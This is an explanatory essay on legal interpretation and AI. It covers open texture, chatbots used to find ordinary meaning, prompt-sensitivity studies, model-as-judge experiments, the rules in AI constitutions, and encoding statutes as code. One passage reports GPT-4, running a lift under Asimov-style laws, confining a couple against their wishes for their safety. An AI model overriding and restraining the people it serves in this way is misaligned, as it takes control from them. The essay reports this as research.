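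By April, the model's error rate on the spacecraft cases had fallen from 10% to 1.5%, although its name had not changed. The researchers work for Aethis, which sells a rules engine as an alternative to asking a model directly, so they have a reason to stress such failures. But they report the improvement openly and present it as a risk in itself, because an organisation can't rely on a measured accuracy that changes without notice.

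*From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) also found that models did significantly worse on nested exceptions than on linear rules of similar length. Models often gave a plausible decision while silently skipping an inner exception, so a reader who saw only the decision could not notice the omission.

### What definitions leave undefined

The vocabulary version of the claim is right about defined terms, which are an important part of legal text. When a law defines a word, the definition is usually in the same document, and a model that sees it doesn't have to guess what the drafter meant. The strongest models of 2026 almost always follow a simple definition they are shown, even when it conflicts with the word's everyday meaning.

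Most words in a statute have no definition. Blair-Stanek and colleagues counted 23,562 unique definitions in the 43,916 sections of the US Code that suited their test, or about one for every two sections. Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that legislators sometimes leave a word such as "reasonable" open on purpose so that courts can decide case by case.

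Ana's statute defines two words, one of them only partly. Section 2 excludes student loans from "income" but leaves open whether other income is counted before or after tax. If Ana's 1,900 is her take-home pay from a salary of 2,300, her claim depends on the answer. Section 2 also does not define "close relative". That made no difference to Ana because her uncle is 72, but if he were 68, her claim would depend on whether an uncle is a close relative. Parliament could add a definition, such as "a parent, a sibling or any other near member of the family", but officials would then have to decide who counts as near.

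## Words the law leaves open, and models as judges of their meaning

If Ana's uncle were 68, two careful officials could agree on all the facts and still decide her claim differently, because the housing law doesn't define "close relative".

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how to apply words the law leaves open. In the past few years, some law professors and an American appeals judge have suggested asking a language model what those words mean.

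### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People use the word "cat" confidently, but their use of it doesn't settle whether this creature is one, because nobody has needed to decide.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about when a pile of sand becomes one. "Gold" is not, because chemists have good tests for it, but someone could find a metal that passes every test and also gives off an unknown kind of radiation. A drafter can reduce vagueness by adding a rule, such as a minimum number of grains for a heap, but no drafter can anticipate every surprise, so even a well-defined word keeps some open texture.

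H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, brought the idea into law. The rule against vehicles in the park comes from a lecture he published in 1958. It plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A judge can simply apply the word in the core, but in the penumbra the word doesn't settle the case, so the judge has to decide it by thinking about what the law should achieve.

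Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* that judges need to know a rule's purpose even in the core. He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is hard to believe the rule was meant for this one. His other example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but is still awake. Read literally, the rule applies only to the first man.

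Fuller thought ordinary cars look like an easy case only because every likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or pedestrian safety, would keep them out. Readers consider the purpose so quickly that they don't notice doing it.

The law professor Frederick Schauer later defended Hart with an argument that seems right to many lawyers. He argued that the truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" does cover trucks. If words had no meaning apart from a rule's purpose, the wording and the purpose could never conflict, and Fuller's example would not be awkward. On this view, the wording gives an answer, and each legal system decides when officials may depart from it. Janeček and Sartor describe the same conflict using a boy called Tom who wants to ride his new bicycle in the park. The guard argues from ordinary language that a bicycle is a vehicle, and Tom's side argues that keeping children's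 bicycles out serves no purpose. To settle the dispute, someone must also decide which kind of argument is stronger.

Neither kind of argument settles Ana's claim. English speakers would differ about whether an uncle is a close relative, and many would want to know how well he and Ana know each other. Parliament didn't state the purpose of section 3. It may have assumed that people who live with family pay little rent, in which case Ana has a good claim if she pays her uncle the market rate. Or it may have wanted to stop families from inventing tenancies to collect the money, and an uncle could do that as easily as a father.

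### Words left vague on purpose

Drafters sometimes choose vague words on purpose. A speed limit of 30 is precise, but it is too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. A duty to drive with reasonable care covers both situations, as well as hazards that didn't exist when the legislature passed the law, such as drivers reading their phones. But a driver may learn what the duty required only when a court decides the case.

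Legislators also leave words open for political reasons. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that they find it easier to agree on a text with several possible meanings, since each side can vote for the meaning it prefers. Government agencies and courts then have to settle the meaning.

American courts limit how vague a criminal law can be. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a Cincinnati law that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and be "annoying" to passers-by, because nobody could tell in advance what the law prohibited.

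Deliberate vagueness is a problem for the idea that interpretation means finding a fact about language. If Parliament wrote "close relative" because its members couldn't agree about uncles, no fact about the phrase's meaning settles whether an uncle counts. Someone has to decide, and in most legal systems that is an official whose decision a court can review.

### Asking a chatbot

Many American judges are textualists. They hold that a law means what its words would convey to an ordinary reader, so the ordinary meaning of a word can decide a case. To find it, judges use their own sense of the language, dictionaries and sometimes searches of large text collections. Chief Justice John Roberts once said in court that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English.

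Critics say these methods leave judges free to pick the answer they want. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, give the example of a Florida judge who struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport in 2022. A federal agency had based the mandate on its power over "sanitation". The judge found two dictionary senses of the word, cleaning something and keeping it clean, and chose the first, which doesn't cover masks. Other scholars repeated her analysis and came to the opposite conclusion.

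Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed language models as a cheap alternative in their 2024 article "Generative Interpretation". One of their cases was a royalty contract for Duke Ellington's music that mentioned the publisher's "other affiliates". New York's highest court had limited the phrase to companies that were affiliates when the parties signed. Under the models' interpretation, it also covered companies that became affiliates later. Arbel and Hoffman also compared embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how close the words are in meaning. For an insurance policy that mentioned "flood", they found that "heavy rainfall" was closer to that word than "burst pipe" was.

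Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit tried a simpler method the same year. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, landscaper James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's garden. A child was injured on it, her family sued, and the insurer refused to cover the claim. Snell's policy covered "landscaping", so the parties disputed whether the trampoline work counted. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was an example. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot both said it could be.

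Newsom published these answers in a separate opinion. He argued that chatbots learn from a very wide range of writing, from novels to comment threads, and so can predict "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases". He thought chatbots were probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, but he called them "one implement among several in the textualist toolkit". In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", he compared the answers of several models.

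The insurer won *Snell* because of Snell's insurance application, not the meaning of "landscaping". Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy, and in it Snell had said that he did no work on playground or recreational equipment. A chatbot given only the word and a description of the trampoline could not have taken the application into account.

### How stable the answers are

There is some evidence for Newsom's view. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, two law professors, asked GPT what share of the public would call various objects vehicles, and its estimates matched a survey of about 2,800 English speakers reasonably well. Results like this are useful to a judge if the answer doesn't depend on how the judge asks the question.

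Jonathan Choi, a law professor who had written hopefully about language models in 2024, tested this in "Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges", using five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's article. He generated 2,000 rephrasings of the question for each dispute and found that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model, and how he converted the model's output into a judgment.

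Purushothama and colleagues used far more disputes, in 138 short stories taken from an earlier study of how people read insurance policies. In one story, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". His satellite navigation device breaks in a minor accident, and the question is whether an ordinary speaker would call it an accessory. In the earlier study, 1,338 Americans read such stories and answered yes, no or can't decide.

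The researchers gave each story to 14 openly available models and to GPT-4, and worded the question in nine ways. One version ended with "yes or no" and another with "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was, or was not, covered. Two versions offered the answers as options A and B, one in each order. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

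Slight changes to the question sometimes reversed a model's conclusion, and results also varied with the model's family and size. The models' answers matched people's only moderately well at best, and some models reached that level on only some of the nine versions of the question. The researchers point out that a party with an interest in the outcome could choose the wording that produces a favourable answer.

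The test is harsh in some respects. It measured the models' immediate answers, without the step-by-step reasoning that newer models do first, and most of the models were fairly small. A double negative ("do you disagree that John is not covered?") also confuses people, and nobody tested whether the 1,338 people would have answered consistently. But the order of "yes" and "no" shouldn't change anyone's answer. Newer models might still fail in the same way, which only a new test could show.

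Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, also found that small changes to a prompt could reverse an answer, including changes a judge might make without noticing. Their larger objection is that a chatbot asked about "landscaping" does not count how people use the word in its training data. It is probably imitating passages in which people discuss what words mean, such as dictionary entries and forum arguments, and what people say about a word can differ from how they use it. Developers also train chatbots further to give answers that raters like, which is a different goal from describing English accurately.

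Waldon and colleagues do see a use for chatbots in a judge's office. A judge could ask for the best arguments on each side and check them independently, as with a bright but unreliable colleague, while giving no weight to the chatbot's own verdict.

### Whether anyone can mark the answers

Grimmelmann and colleagues divide the problem into a reliability gap and an epistemic gap. They demonstrate the first by rerunning several of the enthusiasts' examples, including *Snell*, and getting different results after small changes. The second is that even a perfectly stable method might measure the wrong thing. They compare this to a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. A large, careful survey would give the same result every time, but it would only measure people's opinions about the sun.

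Researchers normally calibrate a method by testing it on questions with known answers, to show that it measures the right thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that this is impossible here because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Researchers can compare a model's answers with a survey, but the survey only shows what people think a word means. They can also compare the answers with past judgments, but judges get some cases wrong, and the model may have seen the judgments in training.

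Pruss and Allen make a different objection, which would apply even to a model that predicted public opinion perfectly. A baby stroller fits one dictionary definition of a vehicle, "a means of carrying or transporting something". Most people would still let it into the park, because they have a view about which harms the rule should prevent. That view is a value judgment. Pruss and Allen argue that a judge who adopts it from a chatbot is still making a value judgment, and that the judgment is no more democratic, since nobody voted for the chatbot's answer.

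Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, respond to the claim that nobody can grade a model's interpretations. They took real contracts, hid one clause, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked readers to choose the right outcome from four options. The hidden clause determined the correct answer. In one case, a rapper cancelled a concert after a fall, and the booking agency still wanted its commission. Under the hidden clause, the agency kept the commission unless it had been grossly negligent.

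Across three such disputes, 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges did so 59% of the time, and six models averaged 88%. When the researchers repeated the test on 119 recent contracts, most of them filed after at least two of the models had finished training, the models scored 87%.

This is good evidence that a contract contains a lot of information about its own missing terms and that models are better than most people at using it. It also shows that researchers can sometimes mark a model's reading of a legal document. It is weaker evidence about open texture. Another section of the rapper's contract, which readers could see, stated that a cancellation did not affect the agency's commission. Finding that sentence in a long document is useful, but no word in the dispute was vague. In the other two disputes, the models did just as well when they saw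 only the contract's title, so general knowledge of how such deals work was enough.

The models did worst where the parties had agreed something unusual. They were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause matched the normal commercial or legal default, and 60% when it didn't. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which had a clause that reversed a common default. One allowed a company to pass on its licence to anyone without asking the owner. The researchers also tested the models on a separate set of disputes, picked because other models usually got them wrong. Reading the contract raised accuracy on a yes-or-no question from 26% to 49%, about as good as tossing a coin, though the low scores are partly a result of how the disputes were picked.

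Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge the main limit of their test. It suits cases in which the parties had agreed on something, or would have if they had thought about it, but not terms they left vague because they disagreed, such as a promise to use "reasonable efforts" or a clause that lets a buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change". Arbel and Hoffman believe such gaps are rarer than scholars have assumed, but they can only guess how common they are in live disputes.

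They suggest that contracts name a model in advance, much as contracts already name the country whose law applies, so that neither side can pick whichever model favours it. But unless the clause also fixed the question, the parties could still argue over how to word it, and in Purushothama and colleagues' test the wording affected the answers.

### Most legal questions are easy

Another reply to the critics is that they study an unrepresentative set of questions. In "Easy Cases" (1985), Schauer argued that law looks uncertain to people who study court decisions because questions with clear answers rarely reach a court. The US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, so a 30-year-old candidate has little reason to sue. People who would clearly lose tend to settle, pay, or never try. The cases that judges decide, and especially the appeals that law students read, are mostly those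 in which both sides thought they could win.

Harry Surden, a law professor and former software engineer, built on this point in "The Variable Determinacy Thesis" (2011). He argued that legal questions differ greatly in how certain their answers are, and that computers could already handle many of the most certain ones. Purushothama and colleagues partly agree, writing that interpretation is usually straightforward. But their 138 stories, like the cases used by Newsom and by Arbel and Hoffman, involve disputed meanings. A model that gives inconsistent answers about whether installing a trampoline is landscaping may still answer consistently when the question is about mowing a lawn.

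The clear-case reply is strong as a claim about law. Most people who apply for Ana's payment live alone, with a partner or with strangers, and officials have no trouble applying "close relative" to them. A model that handled those claims correctly would be useful even if it did very badly on claims involving uncles.

The reply is weaker when applied to models, because a question that is easy for lawyers may still be hard for a model. The tax cases in SARA all have clear answers, yet models took years to get most of them right. Someone also has to separate the easy claims from the hard ones. An experienced official can see that it's unclear whether an uncle is a "close relative" and ask a supervisor. If a model answers "yes, an uncle is a close relative" in the same tone as its other answers, nothing in the answer shows that this claim needs attention.

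Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one without the discussion that people would normally have about it. Their examples include an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. People often settle vague terms too, but the researchers see three differences when a model does it. One model may answer the same question for millions of users. Users tend to treat a fluent answer as final, while they might treat a colleague's opinion as a starting point. Unlike a court or an agency, a chatbot has no appeal procedure and no named author who has to defend the decision.

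The argument is conceptual, and the researchers don't measure how often collapse happens, but it isn't inevitable. Janeček and Sartor asked a version of ChatGPT whether "No vehicles in the park" covers bicycles. The response described "vehicle" as a fuzzy word, listed possible purposes for the rule, such as protecting pedestrians, grass or quiet, and concluded that bicycles were often covered, but not always. This attention to purpose is in line with Fuller's view. Much depends on how an organisation uses the model, because an official form with only yes and no boxes has no room for the list of purposes.

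### A model and 31 judges on the same appeal

Researchers can compare a model's answer to a hard question with what judges do, even if nobody can mark the answer. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn ran on 31 US federal judges. Posner and Saran first circulated results for GPT-4o in early 2025 and tested newer models before the study appeared in a journal.

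The case is an appeal from a war crimes tribunal. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character independently. Half of the judges received an earlier decision under which the conviction should be upheld, and the rest received one under which it should be overturned. Half read that the general regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and the rest read that he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question, so a judge who applied the law strictly would have ignored it and followed the precedent.

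GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It followed precedent to a statistically significant degree, and the defendant's character had no significant effect. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, but the judges did so only about 40% of the time. Law students who had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment upheld it about 91% of the time.

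None of the judges mentioned sympathy in the reasons they wrote, so a model trained on published opinions may miss part of what moved the judges. Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by telling it that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its response acknowledged the defendant's good works and then dismissed them.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a competent but formalistic judge, meaning one who applies the rules whatever the result. They argue that it was probably a worse judge than the humans, since it decided like students and few people think students make better judges than professionals. That inference is open to doubt, because experienced judges may bend rules out of wisdom or simply because they like some defendants more than others. The human results are also noisy, with 31 judges spread over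 four versions. Judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when precedent weighed against it, which no theory of judging predicts.

Posner and Saran ran the experiment 14 more times, with six newer models and with GPT-4o at other settings. In 12 of the runs, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. It followed precedent at one temperature but tended to do the opposite of what precedent suggested at a slightly lower one.

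The experiment also does not test the difficulty that Ana's uncle raises. The precedent stated directly whether "specific direction" was necessary, so the model mostly had to follow a clear statement and ignore a distraction. That resembles applying a definition, which strong models do well. Posner and Saran suggest that AI might one day decide low-stakes, mechanical disputes like this, with human judges reviewing the results.

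### Rules written for models

AI companies now write rules for their own models in ordinary English, and those rules also have open texture. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a "constitution", a list of principles it used in training. A model judged which of several possible answers better fitted a given principle, and those judgments shaped the final system. If judges disagree about the same principle, the training signal is inconsistent.

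He and colleagues give an example using the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. They asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under these laws and told it that passengers had mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It later let them out, on the grounds that holding them longer could do more harm than good.

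To measure disagreement, the researchers turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into plain rules. Five openly available models judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, at least one dissented in more than 85% of them. One of these two rules required the reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

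One dissenter among the five judges counts as disagreement here, so the headline figure may overstate the split. The researchers also apply entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses its words, to the judges' votes. It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers did not compare the models with human judges, who might have disagreed just as often.

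The rules probably caused much of the trouble. If someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, it is unclear whether the reply has to "indicate" any desire about humanity. One model may mark a violation because the reply indicates no such desire, while another may decide that the rule doesn't apply to soup recipes and let the reply pass.

He and colleagues tried two remedies that courts and legislatures also use. The first was to tell all five models to use the same approach to interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or in the light of its purpose. They tested this on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules with the most disagreement. Models with no such instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. But the best approach differed from rule to rule, and for some rules only a few of the 12 approaches helped.

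The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. For this test the researchers used a single model and prompted it to apply each of the 12 approaches in turn, which gave them 12 artificial readers. Another model then proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced the disagreement between the readers. These are three of the five rules, in shortened form, with their average entropy over the 5,000 conversations:

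| Original rule | Entropy | Rewritten rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |

The first two changes turn a duty to act into a duty not to act. A reply about soup doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't promote it, so the readers no longer disagree about whether it follows the rule. Seven people checked the revisions, and for each chosen wording, most saw no substantial change in meaning. Even so, a chatbot that stays silent when a user praises torture arguably obeys the new rule but breaks the old one.

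The researchers acknowledge that their method rewards agreement and can't check whether the new rule is what its authors wanted. Parliament would face the same trade-off with Ana's statute. It could replace "close relative" with "parent, child or sibling". Every official and model would then agree that her uncle doesn't count, but they would also exclude a grandmother, even if Parliament had wanted to include her.

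## How a statute is written as a program

If Parliament replaced "close relative" with "parent, child or sibling", a programmer could turn all of Ana's housing law into software without asking anyone what the phrase meant. Programmers call translating a legal text into a program or a formal logic "encoding". It is the most direct test of the claim that law suits AI because it works like code, since a text that already works like a program should be easy to rewrite as one.

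### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without help from a lawyer. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They used the logic behind Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. The Act's first section became roughly this:

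```
x is a British citizen
  if x was born in the UK
  and x was born on or after the day the Act came into force
  and, at the time of the birth, a parent of x was a British citizen
      or settled in the UK
```

A user typed a question, such as whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. Prolog worked backwards from the conclusion, searching for a rule that would make Peter a citizen and then for facts that met its conditions. Whenever a fact was missing, a question appeared on the screen, such as when Peter was born or who his father was. The output was a yes or no, the section that applied and, on request, the chain of rules that led to the answer.

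The Act also uses phrases it doesn't define, such as "good character". For these, the researchers settled for qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They had the program treat most things it could not show to be true as false, according to an analysis by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law. This works well for exceptions, since most people don't fall under most exceptions. It works badly when a file is incomplete, because the program then treats unknown facts as false.

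OpenFisca is an open-source platform for calculating taxes and benefits. Programmers write each tax or benefit as a formula that takes facts about a person or household, such as salary, and calculates what they owe or can claim. Rates are stored in separate files, each with a start date and a reference to the legislation. In an example from OpenFisca's documentation, a tax on salaries rises from 20% in 2015 to 25% in 2016 and 30% in 2017 without any change to the formula. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission catalogue of public software, lists the French government's benefits simulator Mes aides among OpenFisca's users.

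*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language for statutes, also called Catala. The programmer pastes in a paragraph of the law and writes the code for it directly below, so a lawyer can compare the two. The program takes in the facts of a case, such as the dates when someone owned a house, and computes a legal result, such as the amount of profit that is exempt from tax. Lawyers helped choose the language's keywords.

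### Rules with exceptions

Statutes usually state the general rule first and the exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, which Merigoux and colleagues used as their main example, lets people sell their home without paying income tax on the profit. The next subsection caps this exemption at $250,000. A later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who used it for a different sale in the previous two years.

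Classical logic handles legal exceptions badly because adding facts can never remove a conclusion that already follows. Legal conclusions, as Grimmelmann points out, hold only until someone shows that an exception applies. Under the British Nationality Act, for example, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless the contrary is shown. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the earlier conclusion no longer follows.

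Default logic is a logic for rules that hold unless an exception applies. The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky argued that a version of it, in which some rules take priority over others, suits statutes best, and Catala builds on that version. A rule in Catala has three parts: a list of exceptions, a condition and a consequence. Merigoux and colleagues write it like this:

⟨ exceptions | condition :- consequence ⟩

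The computer works out the exceptions first, and what happens next depends on how many of them are live, meaning that they produce a result in the case at hand:

- If exactly one exception is live, its result replaces the rule's.
- If none is live and the condition is true, the rule stands and its consequence follows.
- If none is live and the condition is false, the rule produces nothing.
- If two or more are live, the program stops and reports a conflict.

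An exception is a rule with the same three parts, so it can have its own exceptions. Merigoux and colleagues found exceptions to exceptions in statutes, though rarely.

### Ana's claim as a program

In simplified code, Ana's housing law looks like this:

```
tenant = rents their home, or is a lodger                  (section 2)
income = money received - student loans                    (section 2)

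blocked = no
   exception: if the person lives with a close relative,
              blocked = yes                                (section 3)
      exception to that: if the relative is over 70,
              blocked = no                                 (section 3, "unless")

payment = 0
   exception: if tenant and income < 2000 and not blocked,
              payment = 300                                (section 1)
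```

An official enters that Ana is a lodger, receives 2,300 a month including a student loan of 400, and lives with a close relative aged 72. The program sets "tenant" to yes and "income" to 1,900. To work out "blocked", it starts with the innermost rule. The relative is over 70, so the "unless" rule applies and replaces section 3's "yes" with "no". Ana is not blocked, so section 1 applies and the payment is 300.

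Changing one fact at a time shows which rule decides each case:

| Case | Blocked | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | 300 |
| Her uncle is 68 | yes | 0 |
| Her uncle is exactly 70 | yes | 0 |
| Ana earns exactly 2,000, plus the loan | no | 0 |

The last two rows test the rules' boundary cases. A programmer who wrote "70 or over" instead of "over 70" would get the first two rows right and the third wrong.

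Suppose Parliament adds a section 4 that entitles tenants under 25 to a payment of 200. A 22-year-old who earns 1,500 and lives alone meets the conditions of both sections. Nothing in the law makes one section an exception to the other, so two exceptions to "payment = 0" apply and the program stops with an error. The programmer then has to ask whether young tenants get 200, 300 or both. In most programming languages, the order of the lines would have determined the payment without anyone noticing.

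The program does not help officials decide whether Ana lives with a close relative, the question that troubled them earlier. The official types in the answer, and the program takes it as given, much as the 1983 program did with "good character".

### What coding delivers

An encoded rule always gives the same answer for the same facts. Language models aren't guaranteed to do this. In the spacecraft test, Claude's error rate changed within weeks under the same model name. Programs are also fast. Merigoux and colleagues encoded the whole French family benefits calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the Social Security Code, and one version of the program took half a millisecond per household.

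Programmers can also test an encoded rule automatically. In OpenFisca, a test is a short file stating, for instance, that someone with a salary of 2,000 should owe 500 in a certain month. After changing the code, the programmer reruns all the tests to see which results have changed.

Tests were central to modernizing the software that calculates French income tax. The tax authority's system dated from 1990 and had about 80,000 lines in a language that only a few specialists knew, plus 6,000 lines of patches. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how Merigoux and others reverse-engineered the system and built a modern replacement for part of it. They checked the replacement against the authority's private tests, and the authority then began moving its production system to the replacement.

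Governments can use encoded rules to estimate what a reform would cost and who would gain. The user runs the current law and the changed law on the same survey data and compares the results. IGF, the French government's finance inspectorate, used OpenFisca's model of France to compare alternative cuts to employers' payroll taxes with the 2023 rules. These simulations assume that nobody changes their behavior in response to the reform. According to OpenFisca's documentation, the software can show how much a universal basic income would add to household budgets, but not how much more people would spend.

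Encoding has also exposed mistakes in official software. Merigoux and colleagues compared their family benefits program with the French state's online simulator and found no differences in the cases they tried. But when they read the simulator's source code, part of OpenFisca, alongside their own, they found that the simulator applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although the Social Security Code exempts those families. OpenFisca's developers corrected the error.

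Sometimes encoding a statute reveals a gap in the statute itself. While encoding the Nationality Act, Sergot and colleagues noticed that it has no provision for an abandoned baby whose parents later turn out not to qualify, a case its drafters seem not to have considered. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act saw a demonstration of the program and remarked that such a tool could also help with drafting.

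### Which provisions suit it

Merigoux and colleagues limit their claims to what they call computational law, meaning rules that describe a calculation and leave little to human judgment. Their examples are taxes, family benefits, pensions, fines and billing contracts. Coding works best for rates, thresholds, dates and eligibility conditions that someone can look up in a record. Chau and Livermore give another example, a version of South Korea's Building Act that software uses to check building permit applications.

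The parts unsuitable for programming are also fairly easy to spot. Sadri left out the sections of the Nationality Act that mostly dealt with criminal offences, amendments to other acts and the Secretary of State's discretionary decisions. Where discretion affected citizenship directly, the researchers wrote one rule for the standard case and another that applied only if the user confirmed that the Secretary of State had made an exception.

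Even a suitable provision usually contains a word or two that the program can't apply by itself. Section 121 applies only to a "principal residence", and if someone has two homes, it may be unclear which one qualifies. The Catala program takes as input the periods when the house was the seller's principal residence, so someone has to decide this before running it.

Encoding about 15% of section 121 took Merigoux, his colleagues and specialist tax lawyers four two-hour sessions. From this they estimated that a small team could encode the entire US tax code in a few years. That seems optimistic, because section 121 is well studied and the estimate assumes that other sections will raise similar problems. But they chose section 121 partly because a lawyer on the team considered it one of the hardest in the code, so many others may be quicker to encode.

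### When a language model writes the program

Language models could cut this cost by reading the text and writing the program. A solver, which is ordinary software that applies logical rules mechanically, then runs it. William Jurayj, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme tested this in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* on the 100 SARA cases that ask how much tax someone owes. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true amount to the nearest dollar.

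The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the model read the statutes and the case and answered directly. In the second, it read the same material and wrote a Prolog program containing the rules and the facts. If the program failed to run properly within ten seconds, they counted that as a refusal to answer. In the third, people had already encoded the statutes by hand. The model saw the five most similar cases with their correct encodings and only had to encode the facts of the new case.

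These are the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals out of 100:

| Model | Answers directly | Writes rules and facts | Writes facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

Writing the whole program helped o3 a lot, but GPT-5 got 23 fewer answers right that way. GPT-5's wrong answers also fell from 24 to 13, because many of its faulty programs failed to run. A taxpayer might prefer this result, since getting no answer sends them to an accountant and a wrong answer can lead to a penalty.

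Jurayj and colleagues measured this trade-off in dollars. They counted a refusal as $270, the average cost of filing a US tax return. An overpayment cost the amount overpaid, and a large underpayment cost a 20% penalty on the shortfall. o3 cost $6,432 per case when it answered directly and $47 when it wrote the whole program. GPT-5 with hand-coded statutes cost about $16. A few very large mistakes dominate these averages, so the exact figures mean little. For instance, GPT-5's cost when answering directly was $299, give or take $288.

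With hand-coded statutes, all three models got between 81 and 87 cases right. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason step by step before answering, did as well as GPT-5. This suggests that encoding the rules is the hard part, and once people have done it, even an older model can handle most of the rest. The method suits organizations that already have the rules as code, such as tax software companies. These results don't show that a model can encode a statute alone, and the price per case leaves out the work of coding the statutes and sample cases.

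Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, also with hand-coded statutes. Using a solver helped weak models most. GPT-4o found the exact tax in 10% of the original cases alone and in 82% when it encoded the facts for a solver. The solver also helped when the researchers changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 54% of the altered tax amounts right alone and 84% with the solver, while GPT-5.1 went from 66% to 77%. On yes-or-no questions involving numbers, GPT-5 was 95% accurate with the solver on every version. Its accuracy when answering directly fell from 98% to 73% across the versions.

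The comparison favours the solver in one respect, because Kordjamshidi and colleagues used the solver's own hand-coded rules to get the correct answers for the altered cases. The rules therefore always matched the answer key, and any mistake on those cases had to come from the model's encoding of the facts.

On questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether someone is a dependent, the models answered 83% to 92% correctly by themselves and 76% to 81% with the solver. The researchers' instructions to the models suggest one reason. The hand-coded statutes accept facts only in a fixed vocabulary with its own conventions. In a "son" fact the model must list the child first, while in a "father" fact the parent comes first. If the model swaps them, the solver treats the child as the parent, even if the model had identified the relationship correctly. A model that answers directly doesn't have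 to follow this format.

### The compiler argument

In *Why have a rules-as-code programming language now that AI solved coding?*, Gorissen extends his argument that models became good at programming because software could check their work, and that his company's language, L4, could provide the same check for law. Type checkers catch errors such as adding a date to a sum of money, and tests fail when a result is wrong. With L4, a model could draft a rule, run it against test cases and correct it until it passed.

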